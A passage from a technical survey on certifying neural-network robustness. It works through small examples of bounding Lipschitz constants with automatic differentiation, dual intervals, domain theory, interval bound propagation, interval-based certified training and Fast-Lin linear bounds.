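$$N(x) = \sum_j a_j\, \sigma(z_j), \qquad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j.$$

By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the input $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j a_j w_{ji}\, \sigma(z_j)\bigl(1 - \sigma(z_j)\bigr).$$

The weights are fixed, so only the slopes vary with $x$. The logit rule gives an upper limit for each slope, and the end of the logit interval farther from 0 gives a lower limit. Using the upper limit of the slope wherever $a_j w_{ji}$ is positive and the lower limit wherever it is negative gives the largest value the derivative could have. Swapping the limits gives the smallest. The larger of these two values in absolute terms bounds the derivative's absolute value, and adding the bounds for all the inputs gives a Lipschitz bound in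 the max norm.

For example, replace both ReLUs in the small network with sigmoids and keep the box from above. The logits lie in $[3.5, 8]$ and $[-2, -0.5]$, so the slopes lie in $[0.0003, 0.0285]$ and $[0.105, 0.235]$. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial x_1} = 4\sigma'(z_1) - 2\sigma'(z_2) \in [-0.469, -0.096], \qquad \frac{\partial N}{\partial x_2} = -\sigma'(z_1) + 2\sigma'(z_2) \in [0.181, 0.470].$$

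The Lipschitz bound is $0.469 + 0.470$, or about 0.94, while the layer product bound is again 3.75. Unlike the layer product, the formula keeps the signs of the weights, so the two neurons can partly cancel. The true local constant is about 0.82. The Lipschitz bound is larger because it combines $z_1 = 8$, which occurs only at $(2, 0)$, with $z_2 = -0.5$, which occurs only at $(1, 0.5)$.

### Symbolic and automatic differentiation

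Working out a formula for the derivative, as above, is called symbolic differentiation. Most software that computes derivatives uses a different method, because it needs their values at only one input at a time.

The simplest alternative is a finite difference, in which the program evaluates the function at two nearby points and divides the change in output by the distance between them. For the sigmoid at logit 2 with a step of 0.1, this gives 0.101, while the true slope is 0.105. A smaller step reduces this truncation error, but rounding error eventually outweighs the improvement because the program is subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Like sampling, a finite difference can give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and rounding error can make even that bound invalid.

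Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to numbers as the program runs. Backpropagation, the usual method for training networks, does this from the output back to the inputs. A version that runs forwards uses dual numbers, which have the form $a + b\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^2 = 0$. The real part $a$ is a value and the dual part $b$ is its derivative. The rules are

$$(a + b\varepsilon)(c + d\varepsilon) = ac + (ad + bc)\varepsilon, \qquad \varphi(a + b\varepsilon) = \varphi(a) + \varphi'(a)\,b\,\varepsilon,$$

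which are the product rule and the chain rule. As *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) notes, the dual part has no truncation error.

To differentiate $\sigma(f)$ with respect to $x_1$ at $(1, 0.5)$, we set $x_1 = 1 + \varepsilon$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. The first pre-activation is $3.5 + 4\varepsilon$. The second has a negative real part, so its ReLU returns 0. The sigmoid turns $3.5 + 4\varepsilon$ into $0.971 + 0.114\varepsilon$, so the derivative is 0.114. This value is exact up to rounding but holds only at this input. Symbolic differentiation uses the same rules to produce a formula that holds for every input, so a verifier can bound it over a whole box.

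If we write the formula out in full, it grows quickly with depth. With a second hidden layer, whose logits are $y_k$ and whose incoming weights are $v_{kj}$, it becomes

$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \sum_j a_k\, \sigma'(y_k)\, v_{kj}\, \sigma'(z_j)\, w_{ji}.$$

There is one term for every route from the input to the output. Ten hidden layers of ten neurons have ten billion routes, and each term contains ten slopes that are themselves formulas in $x$. In practice a program keeps the derivative as a product of matrices,

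$$J = W_{d+1} D_d W_d \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of layer $k$. Jordan and Dimakis write backpropagation in this way, as a recursion from the output to the inputs. Once the slopes are available, the ten-layer example takes only about a thousand multiplications per input. The factored and the expanded form have the same value at every point but can give different bounds over a box, for reasons the next section explains.

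### Gates

Some networks multiply one signal by the sigmoid of another, so that the second signal controls how much of the first gets through. Such a gate computes $g(x, y) = x\,\sigma(y)$ and has the gradient

$$\bigl(\sigma(y),\; x\,\sigma'(y)\bigr).$$

At $y = 0$, the sum of the absolute entries is $1/2 + |x|/4$, which grows without limit as $x$ grows. The gate therefore has no global Lipschitz constant, even though both multiplication by a fixed number and the sigmoid have one. (The swish function from EfficientNet is a gate with $x = y$. It does have a global constant, because $\sigma'(z)$ shrinks faster than $z$ grows.)

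On a bounded region, limits on the values of the signals solve the problem, as with the multiplied signals in EfficientNet. If $x$ is in $[1, 2]$ and $y$ is in $[2, 3]$, then $\sigma(y)$ is at most 0.953 and $x\,\sigma'(y)$ is at most $2 \times 0.105 = 0.210$, so their sum, 1.163, is a valid bound. The true constant is 1.091. The bound is higher because it adds the sigmoid's maximum value, at $y = 3$, to a term that uses its maximum slope, at $y = 2$.

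### Wrong derivatives at kinks

The chain rule is a theorem about smooth functions, and with ReLUs it can fail. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

$$I(x) = 2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals $x$ for every $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0. At $x = 0$ both ReLU terms then drop out, and the program returns a derivative of 2. If PyTorch used a slope of 1 instead, the answer would be 0. Just to the right of 0 the first ReLU is on and the second is off, and just to the left it is the other way round, so both ReLUs are never on or off together near 0. PyTorch chooses the two slopes separately and gets a combination that never occurs. A sampling method that hit this point would report 2 as a lower bound for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

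Jordan and Dimakis rule out such errors with a condition called general position. For any $k$ ReLUs in a network with $d$ inputs, the input points where all $k$ pre-activations are 0 must form a finite union of flat-sided pieces of dimension $d - k$, so no more than $d$ kinks can meet at one point. The function $I$ violates this condition because it has one input and two ReLUs with a kink at 0. The small network satisfies it because its kinks are two lines in the plane that cross at a single point.

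Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for a network in general position, the chain rule gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian when we collect its results over every choice of slope between 0 and 1 at each kink. For the small network at the origin, these results are the vectors $r_1(4, -1) + 2r_2(-1, 1)$, where the slopes $r_1$ and $r_2$ range from 0 to 1. They fill a parallelogram whose corners are the gradients of the four activation patterns.

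They also proved that the networks outside general position have measure zero, so weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1. Even a tiny change to one bias of $I$ can help. If the last term becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 0.001)$, both ReLUs are off between $-0.001$ and 0, so the slope there is 2 and the answer 2 is correct for the altered network. But some design choices break the condition systematically. In a network without biases, the kinks of all the first-layer ReLUs pass through the origin, and there are usually more of these ReLUs than inputs.

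Even one correct derivative at a kink may not be enough. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) studies safety conditions that take the minimum of several functions. It proves that one evaluation with dual numbers returns a corner of the Clarke set (the Clarke Jacobian for a single output) even at a kink, but that enforcing the condition for that corner alone does not guarantee safety. The paper instead enforces the conditions for all the functions close to the minimum. The same problem arises with Lipschitz bounds. At $(1, 1)$, the small network has one corner with norm 3 and another with norm 5, so a bound based only on the first would be too low.

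### Dual intervals

*A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) combines dual numbers with intervals to cover a whole region. Its tool, DeepJ, computes with dual intervals $[a, b] + [c, d]\varepsilon$, where $[a, b]$ contains every possible value and $[c, d]$ contains every possible derivative.

For the small network with a sigmoid on its output, the first pass computes the derivative with respect to $x_1$, starting from $x_1 = [1, 2] + [1, 1]\varepsilon$ and $x_2 = [0, 0.5] + [0, 0]\varepsilon$. The first pre-activation becomes $[3.5, 8] + [4, 4]\varepsilon$, and the other ReLU is off. The sigmoid multiplies the dual part by its range of slopes, $[0.0003, 0.0285]$, which gives derivatives between 0.001 and 0.114. A second pass for $x_2$ gives $[-0.0285, -0.0003]$. The largest absolute values of the two derivatives add up to 0.142,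 as before. Dual intervals also handle gates, because the product rule uses both the values and the derivatives.

If the interval for a pre-activation contains 0, the ReLU could be on either side of its kink, so DeepJ evaluates both cases and takes the smallest interval that covers both. For example, a ReLU turns $[-1, 5] + [4, 4]\varepsilon$ into $[0, 5] + [0, 4]\varepsilon$. Laurel and colleagues proved that the resulting matrix of intervals contains the Clarke Jacobian at every point in the region. For the function $I$ near 0, the method gives $2 - [0, 1] - [0, 1] = [0, 2]$. This interval contains the true slope of 1, so the result is sound, but the Lipschitz bound is twice the true constant.

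The method also covers programs with if-then branches, provided the two branches agree where they meet. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 has slope 0 on both sides of the jump, so without this condition the tool could return a Lipschitz bound of 0. Laurel and colleagues showed that no algorithm can check the condition for every program in their language, so the programmer has to ensure that it holds or use an incomplete check.

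A full Jacobian takes one pass per input, or 784 passes for a 28-by-28 greyscale image. Laurel and colleagues therefore focused on image changes that depend on very few numbers, such as the angle of a rotation or the amount of haze or contrast. In their worked example, a contrast setting between 0 and 0.1 alters two pixels fed to a small network. One pass shows that the outputs change by at most 0.84 times the change in the setting. On a convolutional network with more than 62,000 neurons, the tool analysed 100 images for haze or contrast in a median time of 15 seconds. Its bounds were up to several orders of magnitude smaller than those from multiplying the network's global bound by the local constant of the image change. A version that also accounts for floating-point rounding took about three to four times as long and gave nearly the same bounds.

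### Domain theory

Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, reached the Clarke Jacobian by another route. Domain theory, which computer scientists developed to give programs a mathematical meaning, treats a set such as an interval as partial information about a number, so a smaller set carries more information. Its version of the derivative, Abbas Edalat's L-derivative, starts from statements about regions. Take a convex set $b$ of vectors and an open region $O$, and suppose that for every $x$ and $y$ in $O$ some vector $v$ in $b$ satisfies

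$$f(x) - f(y) = v \cdot (x - y).$$

The L-derivative of $f$ at a point is the intersection of all sets $b$ that bound the slopes of $f$ in some region around that point. For a ReLU at 0, every such region contains pairs of points with slope 0 between them and pairs with slope 1, so the L-derivative is $[0, 1]$. For Lipschitz continuous functions with one output, the L-derivative equals the Clarke Jacobian. The L-derivative suits verification because each $b$ limits how fast $f$ can change throughout a region.

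Zhou and colleagues' tool, lipDT, applies the chain rule to the network's formula and evaluates the result on boxes with interval arithmetic. It then splits the boxes and discards those that cannot contain the steepest point. They proved that the resulting bounds converge to the true constant for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in general position. Without general position, splitting may not help. For example, subtracting a ReLU from an identical copy gives a network that is always 0, but on any box containing the kink, however small, the chain rule yields $[0, 1] - [0, 1] = [-1, 1]$. Each split also halves a box along every dimension, producing $2^n$ boxes for $n$ inputs, so when splitting is needed, the method is practical only up to about ten inputs.

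Zhou and colleagues also guarded against rounding errors by rounding every interval outwards. They tested this on a random network with two inputs, in a box of radius $10^{-7}$ where two kinks cross. The true constant was 0.323, but three other theoretically sound tools, including the one by Jordan and Dimakis, returned 0.041. A certificate based on that number would give a radius almost eight times too large. This case is extreme. On a network for handwritten digits, in a box away from such crossings, the same three tools gave results that were too low by less than one part in ten million.

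Dual intervals and lipDT are both sound, but they lose precision when quantities depend on each other, because intervals cannot represent that dependence. Later tools replaced the intervals with zonotopes, shapes that can represent linear dependence. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation* (Laurel, Yang et al., 2022) obtained Lipschitz bounds up to 11,850 times tighter than those of the leading interval-based tool. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian et al., 2023) improved on the earlier zonotope analysis by a factor of up to 2,750 on its largest convolutional network.

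## Interval arithmetic and why its bounds are loose

Dual intervals and lipDT both use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. If $x$ lies in $[1, 2]$ and $y$ in $[3, 5]$, then $x + y$ lies in $[4, 7]$ and $x - y$ in $[-4, -1]$. Engineers have long used it to track rounding and measurement errors. A network verifier can use it to bound the outputs directly, or to bound the pre-activations and then use those bounds to bound the activation slopes and the Jacobian.

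### Carrying a box through a network

Interval bound propagation applies this arithmetic one layer at a time. The verifier describes a box by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, with one entry for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule for a linear layer as

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

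where $|W|$ is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The centre moves as any single input would. The radius needs absolute values because each incoming neuron could sit at whichever end of its interval pushes the result furthest. For an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, the verifier switches to the limits $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$ and applies the function to both. All this costs about as much as running the network twice.

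The method is sound because every value a neuron can take lies in its interval. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its checker recomputes each neuron's interval from the intervals that feed into it. A certificate from an outside program may give wider intervals than the recomputed ones, but narrower intervals need a separate proof.

On the small network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2)$, with both inputs between $-1$ and 1, the calculation runs as follows:

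1. The input box has centre $(0, 0)$ and radius $(1, 1)$.
2. The pre-activations have centre $(0, 0)$ and radius $(4 + 1,\; 1 + 1) = (5, 2)$, so they lie in $[-5, 5]$ and $[-2, 2]$.
3. The ReLUs turn these intervals into $[0, 5]$ and $[0, 2]$.
4. The output weights are 1 and 2, so the output lies in $[0,\; 5 + 2 \cdot 2] = [0, 9]$.

The true maximum is 5. Because $f$ is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where its values are 5 at $(1, -1)$, 4 at $(-1, 1)$, 3 at $(1, 1)$ and 0 at $(-1, -1)$. Each hidden interval is exact, but the first ReLU reaches 5 only at $(1, -1)$ and the second reaches 2 only at $(-1, 1)$. The last step adds the two peaks even though no single input produces both.

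Splitting the box tightens the bound. If we cut it at $x_1 = 0$, the upper bound is 5 on the left half and 7 on the right, so the bound for the whole box drops from 9 to 7. Cutting both halves at $x_2 = 0$ lowers it to 6. One more cut, at $x_1 = 0.5$ through the quarter with the highest bound, gives 5, which is exact. This took five boxes with two inputs, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

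### The dependency problem

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates the loss of precision with the expression $x - x$ for $x$ in $[0, 1]$, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic computes $[0, 1] - [0, 1] = [-1, 1]$, as though the two occurrences of $x$ could take different values. This is called the dependency problem. If each variable occurs only once in a formula and the operations are continuous, interval arithmetic gives the exact range. In the small network, both inputs occur twice, once in each ReLU.

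The slope of a sigmoid shows how much the choice of formula matters. If the logit lies in $[-1, 1]$, the sigmoid's value $s$ lies in $[0.269, 0.731]$, and so does $1 - s$. Multiplying the two intervals gives

$$s(1 - s) \in [0.072,\; 0.534].$$

The upper limit of 0.534 is more than twice the sigmoid's maximum slope, 0.25. Reaching it would require both $s$ and $1 - s$ to be 0.731, but they always add up to 1. As the interval widens, the upper limit approaches 1, four times the true maximum. In this case the verifier would get a tighter bound by ignoring the logit's limits and using 1/4.

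The equivalent expression $\tfrac14 - (s - \tfrac12)^2$ contains $s$ only once. Its interval bounds are exact: $s - \tfrac12$ lies in $[-0.231, 0.231]$, its square in $[0, 0.053]$, and the slope in $[0.197, 0.25]$. To get these bounds, the program must treat the square as a single operation. If it multiplies the interval by itself, it gets $[-0.053, 0.053]$ for the square and an upper bound of 0.303 for the slope.

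A verifier can also avoid the algebra by using the shape of the slope, as in the logit rule from the previous section. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) extends that rule to any function that falls to its minimum, rises to its maximum and then falls again, though either fall may be missing. The extremes on an interval are then at its ends, unless the interval contains the overall minimum or maximum. Most activation functions in use have slopes of this kind. For swish, the slope is lowest at a pre-activation of about $-2.4$ and highest at about 2.4.

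Rewriting the expression for a single neuron cannot remove dependencies between neurons. Suppose a linear layer rotates two inputs by 45 degrees. A square box of inputs becomes a square standing on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original. Eight such layers return every point to where it started, but the interval radius grows by a factor of $(\sqrt2)^8 = 16$. A verifier that used disks would avoid this growth, because rotating a disk gives a disk of the same radius.

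### Intervals for the Jacobian

To bound the Lipschitz constant, the verifier needs limits on slopes, and the limits on the pre-activations supply them. On the box $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 1]$ both pre-activations of the small network can have either sign, so the slopes $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the two ReLUs each lie in $[0, 1]$. The gradient is

$$\bigl(4r_1 - 2r_2,\;\; -r_1 + 2r_2\bigr) \in [-2, 4] \times [-1, 2].$$

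Both intervals are exact. The first entry is 4 when only the first ReLU is active and $-2$ when only the second is, and those two cases also give $-1$ and 2 for the second entry. The Lipschitz bound in the max norm adds the largest absolute values, $4 + 2 = 6$, while the true constant is 5. An entry of 4 always comes with an entry of $-1$, never with 2, but two separate intervals have no way to record this. (In the 1-norm only the largest entry counts, so the same intervals give the exact constant, 4.)

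A bound of 6 is still much tighter than the layer product bound of 15, and it matches the best repair of the layer product in the max norm. On the box of radius 0.1 around $(0.5, 1.1)$, the intervals are tight enough to show that both ReLUs are active, which gives the exact local constant of 3. So with the rival's score fixed at 1.8, the margin certificate again gives a radius of 0.1.

If the verifier instead uses intervals only to bound the network's values, it certifies a third of that radius. For a box of radius $r$ around the same point, the lower bound on $f$ is $2.1 - 9r$, which falls to 1.8 at $r = 0.033$. The 9 is again the weighted-norm bound, the sum of the entries of $|W_2||W_1|$. Propagating values drops the sign of every weight, whereas multiplying out the Jacobian lets the effects of 4 and $-2$ partly cancel before the verifier takes absolute values.

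With more than one hidden layer, the order of the calculation also matters, because interval arithmetic does not obey the distributive law. If $A = [0, 1]$, then $A(1 - 1)$ is 0, but $A \cdot 1 - A \cdot 1$ is $[-1, 1]$. The expanded form of the derivative has one term for every path through the network, so it repeats a neuron's slope in every path that passes through that neuron. The factored form adds up the paths into a neuron before multiplying by its slope once, so its intervals are never wider than those of the expanded form. Some repetition remains, because each first-layer neuron feeds every second-layer neuron, and the third layer adds the second-layer neurons' intervals as if they were unrelated.

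Meyer multiplies such interval matrices to bound the range of a network's output. If the interval for a Jacobian entry doesn't contain both positive and negative values, the output is increasing or decreasing in that input, so the extremes are at known corners of the input box. On the small box around $(0.5, 1.1)$, this gives the exact range $[1.8, 2.4]$, while interval bound propagation gives $[1.2, 3.0]$. If the interval contains both signs, the method adds a correction. On the box $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 1]$, it returns $[-6, 9]$, which is looser than the $[0, 9]$ from interval bound propagation.

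Bounding the Jacobian of a whole deep network takes many interval products, which can make the bounds wide, but working layer by layer loses the connection to the network's inputs. Nobody can tell in advance which approach loses more precision, so Meyer's algorithm analyses every run of consecutive layers and keeps the intersection of the results. A network with $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ such runs.

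### How the excess grows and shrinks

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the loss by a ratio they call tightness, the radius of the smallest box that contains all the outputs divided by the radius from interval propagation. In a network with linear layers only, the two radii for an input radius $\epsilon$ in every direction are

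$$\bigl|W_L \cdots W_1\bigr|\,\epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for a vector of equal entries. The only difference is whether the absolute values come after the multiplication or before it. A ReLU network behaves like this on any box where no ReLU switches. Around $(0.5, 1.1)$ the small network has radii of $3\epsilon$ and $9\epsilon$, so its tightness is 1/3.

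Mao and colleagues proved that in randomly initialised linear networks tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. A rough calculation shows why. With $n$ hidden neurons, each entry of $W_2W_1$ is a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, which typically grows like $\sqrt n$. The terms in the corresponding entry of $|W_2||W_1|$ are all nonnegative, so their sum grows like $n$. For Gaussian weights the ratio of the first to the second is about $1.25/\sqrt n$, or one eighth when $n = 100$, and each further hidden layer of that width multiplies the ratio by roughly one eighth.

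Interval bounds are also very loose on trained ReLU networks. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compared plain intervals with a symbolic method that stores each neuron as a linear function of the inputs plus error terms, which keeps much of the dependence. The table shows the output interval widths for four networks with ordinary training.

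| Layers × neurons | Intervals, inputs 0.02 wide | Symbolic, inputs 0.02 wide | Intervals, inputs 0.1 wide | Symbolic, inputs 0.1 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 4.70 | 0.62 | 24.31 | 2.5 |
| 3 × 100 | 9.62 | 0.56 | 53.41 | 2.41 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 1,088.51 | 1.20 | 5,385.14 | 4.85 |
| 6 × 500 | 35.15 | 0.08 | 315.58 | 0.41 |

Because the symbolic intervals also contain the true range, the plain intervals were at least 7 times too wide on the smallest network and at least 900 times too wide on the widest, for input intervals 0.02 wide. On a CPU, the symbolic method took about six times as long as the plain one on the smallest network, but only 1.6 times as long on the widest.

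In recurrent models, which apply the same step over and over to a sequence, the losses can pile up in the same way as with the rotations. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested three types. On two of them, the median radius that boxes could certify fell below a thousandth of its initial value as the size parameter $d$ of the test rose from 1 to 128. Disks still kept at least a tenth of it at $d = 1{,}024$. (On the third type, one of the methods in the comparison broke down numerically.)

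The excess width of the interval bound shrinks with the box. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the interval for $f$ around $(0.5, 1.1)$ is $18r$ wide and the true range is $6r$ wide, so halving $r$ halves the excess, though the ratio stays at 3. This makes intervals much more useful on the small cells of a grid than on one large box.

Intervals for the Jacobian tighten faster as the box shrinks. Once a box is small enough to avoid every kink, all the slopes of a ReLU network are known and the Jacobian is exact at any depth. The exceptions are points where kinks cross, such as the origin in the small network. Every box around the origin, however small, contains all four activation patterns, so the max-norm bound stays at 6. For sigmoids, the slope intervals narrow gradually to single values.

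### What interval analysis can prove

Interval arithmetic can give tight or loose bounds for the same function, depending on how the network computes it. One example is the ramp that is 1 up to $x = 0$, falls linearly to 0 at $x = 1$ and stays there. For $x$ in $[0, 2]$, writing the ramp as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ gives the interval $[-1, 2]$. Writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ gives $[0, 1]$, which is exact because $x$ occurs only once and the outer ReLU sets negative values to 0.

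Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within $\delta$ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the set. They cut the function into thin horizontal slices and build a small network for each. ReLUs clip each network's output to the height of its slice, so no slice can add more error than its height, and only four slices lose precision on any box.

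It follows that for any network with good accuracy and robustness, some other network computes nearly the same function, and interval arithmetic can prove nearly everything about it that a complete verifier could. The theorem does not limit the size of that network or provide a way to train it. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the theorem to sigmoids and most other common activation functions in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020). Their construction is exponentially large, and they proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists.

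Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, then proved that exact success is impossible even for three points on a line. The points $-2$, 0 and 2 have the labels $-$, $+$ and $-$, and the sign of the network's output gives its answer. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, and the function $1 - |x|$ gives the correct sign within any radius below 1 around each point. But no ReLU network, whatever its shape, allows interval arithmetic to prove that its answers are correct for all those radii.

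A network that is right for all radii below 1 must be 0 at $-1$ and at 1, where its sign changes. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, the range computed for some interval strictly between them includes that value. So there is an interval inside $(-1, 1)$ on which the network is positive but the analysis cannot rule out 0. For example, if we write $1 - |x|$ as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the analysis gives a lower bound of $1 - 2\epsilon$ on $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, so it cannot prove that the network is positive there once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.5.

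This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which allows an error of $\delta$, because near the boundary the margin is smaller than any fixed $\delta$. A different network can come as close as we like. It uses a second layer of ReLUs to clip a steep step up at $-1$ and a steep step down at 1, each to between $-1$ and 1, then adds the two and subtracts 1. If the steps have slope 100, interval arithmetic proves the right answer for every radius up to 0.99. A global Lipschitz bound certifies a radius of only 0.01 at $x = 0$, where the output is 1, because the network's Lipschitz constant is 100.

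The second layer is essential here. Mirman and colleagues also considered points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ at each point. For any radius $\alpha$ up to 1, if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ such points, interval arithmetic cannot prove that a network with one hidden layer is correct everywhere within $\alpha$ of each point. At a radius of 0.5, this limit applies to nine or more points.

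Both results also hold for bounded increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid, but they don't cover non-monotonic ones, such as the absolute value. A network that uses the absolute value as an activation can compute $1 - |x|$ with $x$ appearing only once, so the interval analysis is exact. But in preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues found that non-monotonic activations made networks no easier to train or to prove correct.

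*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) examines which piecewise linear functions have at least one ReLU network that a given method can analyze exactly. For functions of one variable, interval arithmetic has such a network for every increasing or decreasing function, but not for every convex one. For example, it has none for $|x|$. Linear relaxations, which keep some of the dependence between variables, have one for every convex function as well.

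Even the most precise method that treats each neuron separately gives a loose bound on the two-input function $\max(x, y)$. When both inputs are in $[0, 1]$, the function's maximum is 1. If it is written as $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, that method gives an upper bound of 1.5, and interval arithmetic gives 2. The exact range can be found by hand, because the function increases in both inputs and its extremes are therefore at two corners of the box.

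### Training against interval bounds

However, training can reduce the looseness of interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on the training image and a second loss, computed from the worst scores that the intervals allow over a box around the image. These scores put the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. They started with boxes of radius 0 and widened them slowly to keep training stable.

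They also removed one source of looseness by bounding the difference of two scores without first bounding each score. For the scores $11x_1$ and $10x_1$ from the first section, a box of radius $r$ lowers the proven margin by $21r$ if the verifier bounds them separately, but only by $r$ if it subtracts first.

After such training, the intervals were close to the true ranges. The table gives the share of test images for which each method failed to prove the right answer. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The exact solver had a time limit.

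| Images | Radius | Intervals alone | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

Training was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a rival method with tighter bounds. The rival method also proved less in most comparisons, and later work confirmed this pattern. According to Mao and colleagues, Jovanović and colleagues (2022) attributed it to tighter bounds making the training problem harder to optimise.

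Interval training makes networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, the network classified about half of the unaltered images correctly, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of only 1/255, interval training raised the error on unaltered images from 49% to 84%, and interval bounds proved the right answer for 6% of the images.

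Mao and colleagues attribute part of the looseness to the signs of the weights. In a network with two linear layers, intervals are exact for every box only if all the routes from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The small network does not meet this condition for either input, since the route weights are 4 and $-2$ for $x_1$ and $-1$ and 2 for $x_2$. If no weight is zero and the network has $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, the condition leaves only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined matrix free, or 19 out of 100 for $d = 10$.

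In experiments, interval training made the interval bounds of ReLU networks almost exact. This also helps in verifying Lipschitz constants. Where no ReLU switches, the output radius divided by the input radius is a local Lipschitz bound, and it is close to the true constant if the network's intervals are nearly exact (tightness near 1). But networks can be robust without having tight intervals. One network that Szász and Bánhelyi tested was trained adversarially, on the worst inputs an attack could find, without using interval bounds. For inputs 0.02 wide, interval arithmetic gave an output 29.6 wide, while the symbolic method gave one 0.01 wide.

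Newer training methods therefore use intervals more sparingly. SABR propagates only a small box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples. SABR's training loss is not a sound bound, but this is harmless if a sound verifier checks the trained network.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the best certified training methods still rely on interval bounds and that the resulting networks are still far less accurate than ordinary networks on unaltered images. Earlier papers usually compared methods at a single setting each, often tuned by hand. Kaulen and colleagues tuned every method with the same automated search, covering the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that many older methods had been poorly tuned and that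 recent progress was smaller than the papers had suggested, especially for large perturbation radii. Generally, SABR did best where ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy mattered most.

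## Linear bounds on the Jacobian

Interval arithmetic bounds each entry of the Jacobian separately, so it loses information about which entries are large at the same inputs. In a network with several hidden layers, this loss recurs at every layer. A verifier can keep some of this information by propagating linear functions through the calculation instead of constant bounds.

The verifier first bounds every pre-activation over the box in a forward pass through the network. These bounds show which ReLUs are always on (slope 1), which are always off (slope 0) and which are uncertain (slope between 0 and 1). The verifier then multiplies out the Jacobian from the output back to the inputs, as backpropagation does. The result is a single matrix if no ReLU is uncertain, and otherwise a range of matrices that the verifier has to enclose.

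### Limits on the pre-activations

Tighter limits in the first stage leave fewer ReLUs uncertain. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, computed them with a method called Fast-Lin. If an uncertain ReLU's pre-activation $z$ lies in $[l, u]$, then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over its input interval, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. Fast-Lin uses these lines for linear bound propagation. It replaces each uncertain ReLU with one of them, depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies it. This gives a linear function of the inputs, and the method inserts the limits of the box only after it has that function.

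On the box $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 1]$, the pre-activations of the small network lie in $[-5, 5]$ and $[-2, 2]$, so the upper lines are $z_1/2 + 2.5$ and $z_2/2 + 1$. Therefore

$$f(x) \;\le\; \tfrac12(4x_1 - x_2) + 2.5 + (-x_1 + x_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 4.5,$$

which is at most 6 on the box. Interval bound propagation gave 9, and the true maximum is 5. If a ReLU in a further layer had the pre-activation $f(x) - 7$, intervals would leave it uncertain, but the linear bound proves that it is off.

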